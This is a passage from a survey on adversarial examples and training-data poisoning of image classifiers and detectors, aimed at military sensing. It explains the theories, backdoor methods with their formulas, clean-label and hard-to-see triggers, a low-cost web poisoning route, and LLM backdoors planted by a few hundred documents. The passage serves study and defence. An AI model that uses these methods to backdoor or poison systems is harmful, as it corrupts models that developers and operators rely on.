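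Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from features. They saw Nakkiran's result as support for their explanation of transfer, since perturbations without learnable features also failed to transfer. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the same division between feature-based attacks and "adversarial bugs" to explain why networks trained on filtered data remain weaker than networks trained on attacked images.

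*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) raises a more philosophical dispute, about whether the patterns are properties of the world or artefacts of cameras, file formats and the way people assemble collections. This matters in practice for military sensing because a pattern that comes from one camera's processing may predict the class perfectly in every test on images from that camera but fail to predict it on images from another.

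### More features than dimensions

The feature theory does not explain how a network stores what it has learned. A layer's outputs for one image form a point in a space with one axis per unit. Researchers who study the insides of networks commonly assume that a layer represents each feature as a direction in that space. The space can hold only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has axes, but a layer can hold many more features if their directions overlap slightly. This packing, called *superposition*, works because most features are absent from any one image. ResNet-18, a common image network, has to distinguish 1,000 ImageNet classes using a final list of 512 numbers.

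The overlap has a cost. If feature i is present with strength aᵢ and has direction vᵢ, the network's reading of feature j is

reading of j = aⱼ + the sum, over all other features i, of aᵢ × (vᵢ · vⱼ).

The dot product vᵢ · vⱼ measures the overlap, and the sum is called *interference*. Suppose 500 other features each overlap with feature j by 0.05. If an ordinary photograph contains five of them at full strength, they add at most 0.25, which the network can learn to ignore. An attacker who raises all 500 by 0.04 adds 500 × 0.04 × 0.05 = 1, and the network responds as if feature j were fully present. This is the linear argument applied to a layer's features instead of pixels.

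*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) offers four lines of evidence. One is the theoretical argument that superposition would explain many of the known facts about adversarial examples. For instance, perturbations would look like noise because they slightly change many features that have nothing in common except their overlap with the target.

Two more pieces of evidence come from toy networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. When each feature was made rarer, the networks packed in more features and became more vulnerable to attack, apart from a dip where features lined up in opposite pairs. The effect also ran in the other direction, as training the networks on attacked inputs led them to pack in fewer features. Interference was about twice as high in the non-robust networks as in the robust ones.

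The fourth line of evidence comes from ResNet-18. Nobody can directly count the features in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that approximate each layer's output as a combination of a few features. The approximations were more accurate for more robust versions of ResNet-18, which suggests that those versions had less superposition. Multi-step attacks also raised the number of active features in the last layer from 126 to 351. However, an autoencoder's accuracy is only an indirect measure of superposition, and Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they could not change superposition in a real network to test whether this affected robustness.

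Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, began with an artificial task in which they could recompute the true class after any change to the input. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. When it had fewer, attacks worked, and they closely followed the direction predicted by the overlaps between features. The experiment also gives a reason why attacks made for one network can work on another. Only 5% of attacks transferred when the inputs were unrelated and each network arranged its features differently, compared with 98% when correlations in the inputs forced every network into nearly the same arrangement.

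Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, a current type of image network, with a narrow last layer. In one example, the perturbation that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for horse and raised the score for ship, as expected from the overlaps. The correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions for ten classes, and 0.16 when it had ten dimensions. The comparison included only successful attacks, so attacks still succeeded on networks with hardly any interference in the last layer. Interference in earlier layers may have been responsible, but the measurements do not show this. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause the weakness but is not required for it.

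To explain why training on attacked images reduces superposition, Elimadi (2026) proposes in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* that such training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer to pack. Elimadi tested this on the same toy network, with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and counted the weak ones as non-robust. Training on attacked inputs removed exactly the 70 weak features at all four rarity settings, while ordinary training removed none at two of them.

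The result is clear-cut partly because of the settings. Strong features could reach 6 and weak ones only 0.2, while the attacker could change an input by about 1, a tenth of the average input's length. The attacker could therefore shift any weak feature by several times its maximum value, so keeping one would have been pointless. If the mechanism holds in real networks, it also complicates Gorton and Lewis's case, because lower superposition could then be a side effect of dropping fragile features and contribute little to robustness by itself.

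### The space a network assigns to a class

Goodfellow and colleagues found in 2014 that a digit classifier identified 98% of 10,000 images of random noise as digits, with an average confidence of 93%. Salvatore and colleagues start from this kind of error and study how much of the input space a network assigns to each class.

They define a network's *perceptual manifold* for a class c as the set of all possible images that it assigns to c with high confidence:

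PM = {x in [0, 1]^D such that p(c | x) > 0.9},

where D is the number of values in an image. To collect samples, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network's confidence in the class passes 90%.

They measure the size of this set mainly by its *participation ratio*, an effective number of dimensions. A standard calculation splits the variation among the samples into independent directions, with an amount of variance λ along each. The ratio is

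(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²).

Three directions with equal variance give 9/3 = 3. Variances of 10, 1 and 1 give 144/102, or about 1.4, because most of the variation is along one direction.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy and no robustness, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For the real photographs in a class, it was about 10, and a second method based on distances between neighbouring samples gave about 20. At ImageNet size, the figures were more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions for the network and about 20 for the photographs.

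CLIP, the substitute model in the attacks on commercial systems, learned from pictures paired with text instead of from a fixed list of classes. Its perceptual manifolds were just as large. The images it matched strongly to "a photo of a bedroom" all looked like noise to a person and had a participation ratio above 135,000. The same was true of the images it matched to a string of random letters.

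Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set with so many dimensions must pass close to almost any image, so that a picture of a dog is always a short step from the network's "cat". They make this precise for a simplified case, an ellipsoid with d dimensions placed at random in the space of images. The expected squared distance from a random image to it is approximately

(D − d)/6 + (√(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the ellipsoid's effective radius and the second term counts as zero if R is larger than √(d/6). The ellipsoid is flat in D − d directions, and each of these adds 1/6, the average squared difference between two random pixel values. In the other d directions, only the distance beyond the ellipsoid's edge counts.

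For D = 3,072 and the paper's choice of radii (R is about 19), an ellipsoid with 20 dimensions lies at a squared distance of about 509, barely closer than another random image at 512. With 3,060 dimensions, the formula gives about 13. The paper's simulation at full dimension gave about 50, because the formula treats the ellipsoid as a sphere. Even 13 is far for an attacker, since changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 covers a squared distance of only 3. The ellipsoid model explains why more dimensions mean less distance, but it does not reproduce the tiny perturbations that work on real networks, whose class regions are closer still.

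The theory implies that more robust networks should have smaller perceptual manifolds that lie further from a random image. Salvatore and colleagues checked 18 CIFAR-10 networks from a public ranking, with robust accuracies from 0 to over 70%, and found both trends. The most robust network still had a participation ratio of around 250, about 25 times that of real photographs. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the three smallest classes had ratios of 80 to 140, and samples from them were recognisable as a deer, a dog and a horse. But the relationship is loose. A network with 43% robust accuracy had class ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, so a network can become much more robust while some of its classes stay almost as large as before.

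The sampling method is another reason for caution. The search starts from random noise, which varies equally in all 3,072 directions. If a small change makes the network 90% confident, each sample is still mostly its original noise, so the ratio will be near 3,072 regardless. The samples from ordinary networks had a variance of about 0.1 in most directions, close to the 0.083 of pure noise. It seems safer to conclude that a network's "cat" region passes near almost every noise image than that it fills almost the whole space. In that case, dimension and distance measure much the same thing, and their agreement across the 18 networks is weaker support than two independent tests would provide.

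### One fact or several

Most of these accounts can be true together. The feature theory concerns which patterns in the data are worth learning, superposition concerns how a layer stores them, and the perceptual manifold account describes the resulting regions of image space. Because networks are nearly linear, an attacker can easily exploit all of this with a gradient. Stevinson and colleagues offer their work as a complement to the older theories, and Elimadi's proposal combines two of them.

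Researchers disagree mostly about which explanation is fundamental. Ilyas and colleagues treat fragility as a property of the feature itself, while Stevinson and colleagues hold that the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which directions it overlaps with. Gorton and Lewis reinterpret the mislabelling experiment in line with the second view, arguing that the perturbations taught the new network about trucks because they activated overlapping combinations of useful features. Salvatore and colleagues object that robust networks do more than ignore certain features, since their class regions shrink as a whole. Experiments on fully trained networks alone seem unlikely to settle this, because a network that drops thousands of fragile features would probably show the same shrinkage.

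The evidence on causes is uneven. The strongest comes from Ilyas and colleagues, who changed the training data and saw robustness change in networks that read real photographs. The superposition researchers changed the amount of packing and saw robustness change, but only in toy networks. The perceptual manifold results for real networks are correlations. Developers made the robust networks in the ranking mostly by training on attacked images, which may shrink the class regions and improve robustness by separate routes. Part of the link between region size and robustness also holds almost by definition, since a network that resists small changes to a picture of a dog cannot have its "cat" region right beside that picture. A direct test would be to shrink the regions by some other means and then attack the network, but none of the 18 networks was trained specifically to shrink them.

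Both explanations attribute the transfer of attacks between networks to similarities that come from training data, whether the networks share fragile features or arrange overlapping features in similar ways. This fits the RAND tests, where attacks built on a home-made substitute model worked nearly as well as attacks built with the exact weights. It also suggests that detectors from two suppliers may fail on the same altered image if they were trained on the same image library, even if their designs differ.

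## How polluted training data plants hidden errors

An attacker who can add pictures to an image library that several suppliers share can plant a weakness in their networks through training, rather than having to search the finished networks for one. Poisoned data can make a model less accurate at everything, cause one error that the attacker chose in advance, or plant a backdoor, which leaves the model working normally until a trigger appears. Ordinary testing should catch a general decline in accuracy, but it is much less likely to catch a single chosen error or a backdoor.

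### Lower accuracy everywhere

An attacker who wants to cause general damage looks for the poisoned data that gives the trained model the highest loss on ordinary inputs. This data is harder to compute than an adversarial example because every change to it also changes the weights that training produces.

In the truck-and-tank unit, a few carefully chosen errors can do more damage than the same number of random ones. With all fifty training points at the centres of their clouds, the average slope for w₁ was −0.75, so training raised w₁. Flipping five of the fifty labels at random only weakens the slope to −0.60, so training still raises w₁. But suppose an attacker leaves the fifty labels correct and adds five points at (−15, 0), far out on the truck side, with the label "tank". Each contributes +7.5, ten times as much as a correctly labelled point and in the opposite direction. The average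 slope becomes exactly 0, so the first training step leaves w₁ unchanged.

Points that extreme would stand out in any plot of the data. Pixel values must stay within a fixed range, so an attacker working with images has to search for less obvious poison, as Biggio and colleagues did with their single digit. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) note in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that large modern networks also tolerate a great deal of random label noise, but tiny amounts of chosen noise can produce targeted mistakes. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang found in 2017 that poison amounting to 3% of the training set cut overall test accuracy by 11%, even with strong defences in place, though a developer who tested the model at all would probably notice such a drop.

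### One chosen picture

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, found a way to cause a single error without any false labels. Suppose the attacker wants a network to take one particular picture of a tank, t, for a truck. The attacker starts from an ordinary picture of a truck, b, and computes a poison picture

p = the x that minimises ‖h(x) − h(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²,

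where h(x) is the list of numbers that reaches the network's last layer. The first term is small when the last layer receives nearly the same numbers for the poison as for the tank. The second is small when the poison still looks like the original truck, and β sets how much that matters.

A person checking labels would correctly call p a truck. Training then has to place p on the truck side of the decision boundary. Because h(t) is almost identical to h(p), the tank picture t usually ends up on that side too, although the attacker never altered it. Shafahi and colleagues call this a feature collision.

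The researchers tested the attack on a pretrained network, retraining only its last layer to tell dogs from fish, a common shortcut when examples are scarce. The training set held 900 pictures of each animal plus one poison picture. In 1,099 trials, each with a different target, the attack succeeded every time, with a median confidence of 99.6% in the wrong answer. Overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. The attack worked just as well when no pixel value could change by more than two brightness steps. The attacker needed the original network's weights, which are often public, but no knowledge of the other training pictures.

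The perfect score was partly due to the set-up. The last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 pictures to fit, so it was certain to fit the poison. When Shafahi and colleagues instead retrained every layer of a small CIFAR-10 network, a single poison picture failed because the early layers changed until the poison no longer produced the same numbers as the target. To prevent this, the researchers made 50 poison pictures from 50 different originals and blended a copy of the target into each at 30% opacity. About 60% of attacks then succeeded.

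In these trials, the network misclassified the exact photograph the attacker had used to make the poisoned data. A vehicle in the field looks different with every change of angle or light, and the attacker cannot predict which image the drone will capture. Feature collision is therefore poorly suited to hiding vehicles, though it might work for a fixed site that satellites photograph in much the same way each time.

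### A hidden rule and its trigger

A backdoor avoids this difficulty because the attacker decides what will set it off. In the usual method, the attacker copies some training pictures, adds a trigger and gives the copies a false label. *DETOUR* (2026), a paper on attacking object detectors, writes the picture with its trigger as

x′ = x · (1 − m) + t · m,

where t is now the trigger pattern and m is a mask, equal to 1 where the trigger covers the picture and 0 elsewhere.

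Suppose the truck-and-tank unit has a third input, x₃, which is 1 if a yellow square is present and 0 otherwise. Training on clean data has produced w₁ = 2, so a tank at (1.5, 0) scores 3, or 95% confidence in "tank". The attacker then adds pictures of tanks with yellow squares, labelled "truck". Clean pictures all have x₃ = 0, so they contribute nothing to the slope for w₃, and only the poisoned pictures determine that weight. If w₃ reaches −6, the same tank with a yellow square scores 3 − 6 = −3, or 95% confidence in "truck". Pictures without a square still get the same answer as before, because their w₃ is multiplied by 0.

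A real network has no input dedicated to yellow squares, so its layers have to learn to detect them. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) showed in *BadNets* that ordinary training can produce such detectors. In a digit classifier, they found first-layer filters that responded to the trigger, which in one version was a single bright pixel. They then poisoned a US traffic-sign detector so that it would read stop signs as speed limits when the signs carried a trigger about the size of a Post-it note. The table gives percentages.

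| Trigger | Average accuracy, normal signs | Accuracy on normal speed-limit signs | Stop signs with trigger read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest training) | 90.0 | 88.3 | not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3 | 82.9 | 90.3 |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1 | 76.3 | 94.2 |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2 | 84.7 | 93.7 |

The flower model scored slightly better on normal signs than the one trained on clean data. The bomb model scored 12 points lower on speed-limit signs, a drop hidden by the averages. A tester who checked each class separately might have asked why. Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model classified the stop sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

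### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Suppose a test set contains 500 pictures of tanks and 500 of trucks, none with the trigger. A clean model classifies 950 correctly and a backdoored one 947. This difference of 0.3 percentage points is smaller than the roughly 0.7 points by which accuracy typically varies with the choice of pictures for a test set this size, so nobody would reject the backdoored model on this evidence. But if it were then shown 100 tanks with the trigger on their roofs, it might classify 90 of them as trucks.

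A backdoored model can even score higher in testing than a clean one. Developers often set aside part of a collection for testing, so if the collection is poisoned, the test set will be too. Suppose ten of the 1,000 test pictures carry the trigger and a false label. The backdoored model's answers match about nine of the false labels. The clean model usually identifies the tanks in these pictures correctly, so nearly all of its answers on them are marked wrong. As a result, the clean model scores about 94.1% and the backdoored one about 94.7%.

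*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) derives the small loss of accuracy mathematically for a very simple network with idealised data. If a share π of one class is poisoned, accuracy on clean data changes only in proportion to π², so halving the poison cuts the loss to a quarter. The poison shifts the scores of both classes in proportion to π, but one class gains what the other loses, so the average hardly changes.

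### Poison that is harder to see

A yellow square is easy to notice, so an attacker can instead spread the trigger thinly over the whole picture. As in the linear case, many tiny changes add up if they match the signs of the network's weights. An adversarial example has to match weights that already exist, but a poisoner can choose the pattern first, and training then produces weights that match it.

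*Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform* (2022) applies the idea to overhead images. The method separates an image into broad shading and fine detail, then blends in the broad shading of a second image, the trigger. Leaving out the trigger's fine detail makes it hard to notice. The attack worked on four public datasets, both for labelling whole scenes and for labelling each pixel. Other attackers have used faint reflections or slight warping, according to Feng, Su and colleagues in *Lilith* (2026). Such triggers suit an intruder who can edit image files while the system is in use, but are of little help to an opponent who has only paint and panels. In *AutoDetect* (2025), a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues consider such access to image files unrealistic against well-protected military systems and expect attackers to use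 a printed patch on a tank or building instead.

False labels can also give an attack away, but attackers don't always need them. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) describes a clean-label attack, in which the attacker adds the trigger only to pictures that already belong to the desired class, hoping that the network will learn to associate the two. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute gives an example from students at Texas A&M University, in which a pattern hidden in training pictures of stop signs later makes a car brake at a speed-limit sign bearing the same pattern. However, a network can recognise a stop sign from its shape, so it may never learn the pattern. Some attackers therefore distort the pictures first to make the natural features less useful. *Checkerboard* (2026) describes a trigger that the attacker can design without any training pictures, substitute model or numerical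 search, knowing only that the task is to classify natural images.

### How much poison an attacker needs

The $60 figure that NSA quotes comes from Carlini and colleagues, who in 2022 counted the pictures that ten public collections listed at expired web domains and looked up what the domains would cost. For $60, an attacker could have controlled about 40,000 pictures, or 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million pictures with captions. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of a collection, depending on which one. Older collections were cheaper to poison because more of their domains had expired.

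Earlier experiments had found that poisoning 0.01% of such a collection was enough for some attacks. But in those experiments the attacker also wrote the captions, while someone who buys an expired domain controls only the picture. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real case of such a collection being poisoned. The Naval Institute article says there are plenty of real examples of data poisoning, but the two it names, a turtle that Google's software mistook for a rifle and a Tesla lured towards oncoming traffic, involved manipulating the input to a trained model rather than its training data.

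Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, that planting a backdoor in a language model took about the same number of poisoned documents even when the training set was much larger. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. A hundred documents were not enough. When the researchers continued training on clean text after a related attack, the backdoor slowly weakened.

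Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where adding clean data makes the poison stronger. They mostly used small language models, which they *fine-tuned* (trained further on a smaller dataset). In one experiment, a model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to a user called Michael. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists written for other users without the instruction, the fine-tuned copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

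They repeated the test with an image classifier, which is more relevant to sensors. The poison was 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the label "7". The rest of the training set was correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s without the patch. When new 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s had the patch, the classifier labelled 9.8% of them as 7s. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch to the training set raised this to 60.5%. Adding 9,000 more 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered it to 6.2%, so the quantity of data did not cause the increase.

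The explanation is that the poison alone supports two rules equally well: "the digits 0 to 4 are sevens" and "anything with a patch is a seven". Clean examples of 0 to 4 rule out the first. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple regression model, in which the share of the poisoned behaviour that appears when the trigger is present is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists attributing the poisoned behavior to the task and the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 0.76. If the clean examples are unrelated (q = 0), L stays at 0.03.

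In the image experiment, the patch worked on the digits 0 to 4 with or without the clean data. Adding the clean data extended the backdoor to digits that nobody had poisoned. A military equivalent would be a trigger planted on pictures of trucks that also worked on tanks. This result also means that a developer who trains a trial model on one suspect batch and finds nothing wrong has not shown that the batch is safe to mix with the rest of the training data.

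It is doubtful whether the figure of 250 applies to image or radar models, because Souly and colleagues tested only text. Seddik and Seddik's theory partly supports their finding. In modern networks, which adapt their internal features to the data, the trigger strength needed grows as π^(−1/4) when the poisoned share π shrinks, compared with π^(−1/2) in networks with fixed features. If a collection grows twentyfold and the number of poisoned items stays the same, the trigger must become about 2.1 times as strong, compared with 4.5 times for fixed features. The theory therefore implies that a bigger collection offers only a little protection. In their tests on three small image collections, feature learning also lowered the strength required.

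Military image collections are small. TNO's set of military and civilian vehicles has 1,456 pictures, so 250 poisoned pictures would be 17% of it. Slipping in that share would be much harder for an attacker than planting 250 pages on the open web, so the public collections used to pretrain a network are the more promising target.

### Object detectors are harder to poison

Most of these experiments used classifiers. *BadDet* (2022) adapted backdoors to object detectors and defined four attacks. The trigger can make a detector report an object that is not there, mislabel an object near the trigger, mislabel every object in the picture, or miss an object.

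Liezenga and colleagues tested two military vehicle detectors against the attack that mislabels everything, using "military truck" as the false label and patches of nine sizes. The table shows the range of results across patch sizes, in per cent. The F1 score measures performance on clean pictures, accounting for both missed objects and false reports.

| Detector | Share poisoned | F1 score, clean pictures | Attack success |
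|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0 | 94.2 | not applicable |
| YOLOv3 | 30 | 77.4 to 86.0 | 17.3 to 28.9 |
| YOLOv3 | 40 | 62.0 to 75.1 | 35.0 to 52.2 |
| YOLOv10 | 0 | 94.9 | not applicable |
| YOLOv10 | 20 | 87.9 to 92.2 | 5.2 to 10.0 |
| YOLOv10 | 30 | 79.9 to 86.1 | 17.3 to 39.4 |
| YOLOv10 | 40 | 64.6 to 76.7 | 37.1 to 49.5 |

This result is the best evidence for the sceptics. The attacker has to corrupt almost a third of the collection to get a modest effect, and the damage to normal performance would reveal the attack. Even the modest effect may have little to do with the patch. In many cases the detectors mistook clean pictures for military trucks at least as often as patched ones, which suggests that they had simply learned from many wrong labels. The result comes from a single, fairly crude attack on a small collection, so it does not rule out better attacks.

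Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, reach a similar conclusion about poisoned data in tests on everyday objects. Under the older BadDet method, three detectors gave more than 99% of triggered objects the attacker's label. However, they still reported the true class for 45 to 76% of them, so an analyst would have seen both labels. Poisoning alone made objects vanish in 29 to 98% of cases, depending on the method and detector. Dunnett and colleagues then assumed an attacker who controls the training program. They added a penalty to the loss that grows without limit as the detector's confidence in a triggered object's true class rises. With this penalty, objects vanished in 97 to 98% of cases. Standard scores on clean pictures fell by about one point for two of the detectors and by six for the third.

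### Backdoors in pretrained models

A force that buys a model, or downloads one to build on, gives the supplier this kind of control. Gu and colleagues simulated a customer retraining the last layers of their poisoned US sign detector on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The new model did slightly better on normal signs than one built on a clean original (74.9% against 72.7%), but its accuracy dropped to 61.6% when the yellow square was present. If the attacker multiplied the weights of the trigger-detecting units by 20 before handing the model over, accuracy with the square fell further, to 45.1%, but normal accuracy also fell, to 68.3%.

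Attackers have since developed backdoors that are better at surviving retraining. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) concerns models that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot movements. The attacker identifies which parts of a model barely change during fine-tuning and puts the backdoor only there. After the customer had fine-tuned on clean data, the trigger still worked in 79.8% of trials on real-world robot tasks, compared with 36.6% for an earlier method. Normal performance was 95.0%, compared with 96.4% for an unaltered model. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes a backdoor in pretrained image networks that fine-tuning itself activates. Customers cannot find it by inspecting their fine-tuning images, because those images contain no poison.

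Published tests on overhead imagery are less developed. *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing*, a 2022 survey, describes the first backdoor experiments on satellite images. The researchers gave the poisoned images false labels, and the attack worked against VGG-16, a standard classifier, on two datasets, one of land use and one of road quality. None of the experiments described here used radar images or radio signals, so any figure for how much poisoned data it would take to compromise a model trained on them is a guess.

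### The same faults without an attacker

Careless labelling can produce every fault an attacker might aim for. The TNO detectors are an example of general decline, since wrong labels alone seem to have caused most of their errors. Random mistakes are fairly harmless in small numbers, judging by the slope of −0.60, but consistent mistakes are more dangerous.

*Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) points out that if someone relabels every picture of a table with a pencil on it as "chair", the pencil becomes a trigger. The researchers searched two large public image collections, ImageNet and Open Images, for everyday objects that could serve as triggers, and trained working backdoors with them. They changed the labels on purpose, but an annotator who always mistakes tanks under camouflage nets for trucks would have the same effect by accident, with the net as the trigger.

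A model can learn a misleading feature even from correctly labelled pictures if they are too alike. Suppose nearly all of a collection's pictures of one rare missile launcher were taken on a single concrete parade ground. Concrete then acts like x₃ in the toy unit, and training gives it a large weight. The model may report a launcher wherever there is concrete, and miss one parked in a wood. If the test pictures come from the same parade ground, the test will not reveal the problem. Seddik and Seddik cite an argument by Khaddaj and colleagues that a backdoor is just a strong misleading feature of this sort.

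Radar seems prone to this problem. According to *SRAW-Attack* (2026), biased collections of SAR images make networks more likely to rely on the clutter around a target, and maps of what influenced one network's answers showed that the background had more influence than the vehicle. The paper also warns that such a network can look robust for the wrong reason, because an attack that alters only the vehicle leaves most of the evidence the network uses untouched.

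An accidental trigger tends to turn up more often than a planted one. Gu and colleagues put their bright pixel in a corner that was always dark in normal digits, so that nothing would set off the backdoor by chance. Accidental triggers such as concrete, nets and radar clutter are common, so the fault will probably appear soon after the system moves to new terrain. A planted trigger can stay unused until the attacker needs it.

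## What human observers notice and what they miss

Papers on adversarial examples and backdoors often call the changes they study "imperceptible", a word that covers three different situations. People may be unable to see the change at all, in which case a person who checks a training set or watches a live feed offers no protection against tampering. They may see it and take it for something harmless, such as compression noise or a dirty lens. Or they may see it and still not guess what it does to the network.

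Experimenters test what people notice by asking them to pick out altered pictures, judge how genuine a picture looks, or guess the network's wrong answer. An adversarial example need not pass any of these tests, as long as a person still judges the content correctly. The Post-it note that Gu and colleagues stuck on a stop sign was in plain view, but few drivers would have taken it for an attack.

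### Small changes across the whole picture

Redgrave and Czajka recruited 330 people online, showed each of them 50 pictures of birds, and asked whether each picture had been altered. The pictures were ten photographs, each shown in its original form and as four attacked copies, with changes of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Before starting, participants saw examples of a strong and a weak change next to unaltered pictures. They almost always missed changes of 1/255, but caught most of those at 4/255 and over 80% of those at 8/255.

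Four in five pictures were altered, so someone who answered "altered" every time would have been right 80% of the time. The participants cannot have done that, or they would have caught the 1/255 changes too. The 1/255 result matters most for a defender because the undefended bird classifiers got almost no pictures right at that limit, so an attacker who has such a network's weights doesn't need to make changes that people can see.

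Attackers without the weights need larger changes. In a test of M-Attack-V2, the transfer attack on commercial models, participants saw 25 altered and 25 unaltered pictures in random order and labeled each one. At 16/255, they flagged 42% of the altered pictures and 2% of the unaltered ones. At 8/255, they flagged 27.4% and 6.9%, so about 60% of their answers were correct, compared with 50% for guessing. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), which covers changes that stop image generators from copying a person's face, reports nearly the same accuracy for face photographs at 8/255 (60.8%) and chance level at 4/255.

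People caught over 80% of altered pictures in one study and 27.4% in another, at the same limit. Redgrave and Czajka's participants had an easier task in some respects, since they saw the same bird five times and could compare versions. The attacks also produced different patterns, some much easier to see than others.

### Patches and triggers

An adversarial patch is usually garish because the attacker changes only one area of the picture but puts no limit on how much the pixels there can change. In *IAP*, Dutta and Zhang (2025) tried to make patches that people would not see. Their program looks for an area that matters to the network's answer and is busy enough to hide a change. It then makes pixels there lighter or darker while keeping their basic colour. The patch covers 14% of the picture.

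Twenty-eight people took part in a test of the new patch, all with a background in machine learning and most familiar with adversarial examples. Each person saw 20 pairs of pictures, one clean and one altered, and could answer that the left one was altered, the right one, both or neither. They identified the altered picture in 4.2% of pairs with the new patch, compared with 94.5% for an older kind that used projected gradient descent within a limit of 16/255. Choosing among the four answers at random would have scored 25%, so participants were evidently calling most of the new pairs clean instead of guessing.

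This is the most striking evidence that people cannot see these changes, though it applies to image files. The attacker had the network's weights and fitted each patch to one photograph. A printed panel would be much harder to blend into its background.

Backdoor triggers have become harder to see as well. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, argued that people are good at spotting things that do not belong in a picture and bad at noticing slight distortions of its shape. Their trigger is therefore a warp. They lay a grid of 4 × 4 points over the picture, shift each point by a small random amount, and stretch the picture smoothly to fit. The same warp serves as the trigger every time. Testers who knew what to look for then sorted traffic signs into clean and altered, with these error rates in per cent:

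| Trigger | Altered signs missed | Clean signs called altered | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted patch | 8.7 | 6.1 | 7.4 |
| Second picture blended in | 1.4 | 10.1 | 5.7 |
| Faint stripes | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Reflection | 2.3 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Warp | 38.6 | 17.4 | 28.0 |

The testers caught about six in ten warped signs. But almost everyone who was looking for the older triggers spotted them, including some that their inventors had presented as natural-looking.

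*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) describes a newer attack that was harder for people to detect. It targets developers who enlarge a small training set with generated pictures. Twenty people were told what triggers usually look like and that each group of five training pictures contained a poisoned one. They did no better than guessing when asked to pick it out. The attack also leaves the labels correct, so someone reviewing such a collection would see nothing wrong with the pictures or their labels.

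### Changes with no size limit

Some attackers drop the limit ε. They recolour parts of a picture, or have an image generator redraw it, and rely on the result looking natural. These attacks aim to be undetectable in the second sense, meaning that the change is visible but arouses no suspicion.

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, tested six such attacks with 346 people, after screening out those who failed a colour-vision test or misunderstood the task. Each person rated 50 unaltered and 50 altered photographs from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). An attack passed if its pictures scored, on average, within 0.2 points of the unaltered ones. The researchers required positive evidence of this similarity, because a small study can fail to find a difference that exists.

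All six attacks failed. The table also shows how often each attack fooled the target network, how often OpenAI's GPT-4o flagged the altered pictures, and a combined score from eight automatic measures of image quality, where 40 is the best possible.

| Attack | Fooled the network (%) | Rating, altered | Rating, unaltered | Flagged by GPT-4o (%) | Automatic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv (recolouring) | 14.2 | −1.06 | 0.92 | 89.1 | 21 |
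| cAdv (recolouring) | 30.8 | −1.67 | 0.92 | 90.2 | 19 |
| NCF (recolouring) | 92.2 | −1.69 | 1.03 | 94.7 | 31 |
| DiffAttack (image generator) | 45.2 | −1.39 | 1.00 | 88.7 | 21 |
| AdvPP (image generator) | 8.1 | −0.52 | 0.59 | 29.5 | 17 |
| ACA (image generator) | 42.8 | −1.16 | 0.72 | 61.4 | 11 |

Even for AdvPP, the gap between altered and unaltered pictures was 1.1 points, more than five times the allowance. AdvPP also rarely fooled the network, and NCF, which fooled it most often, was the most obvious to people. The attacks targeted a network hardened against small changes, which may have forced them to make cruder ones. Subtler changes might have fooled an undefended network.

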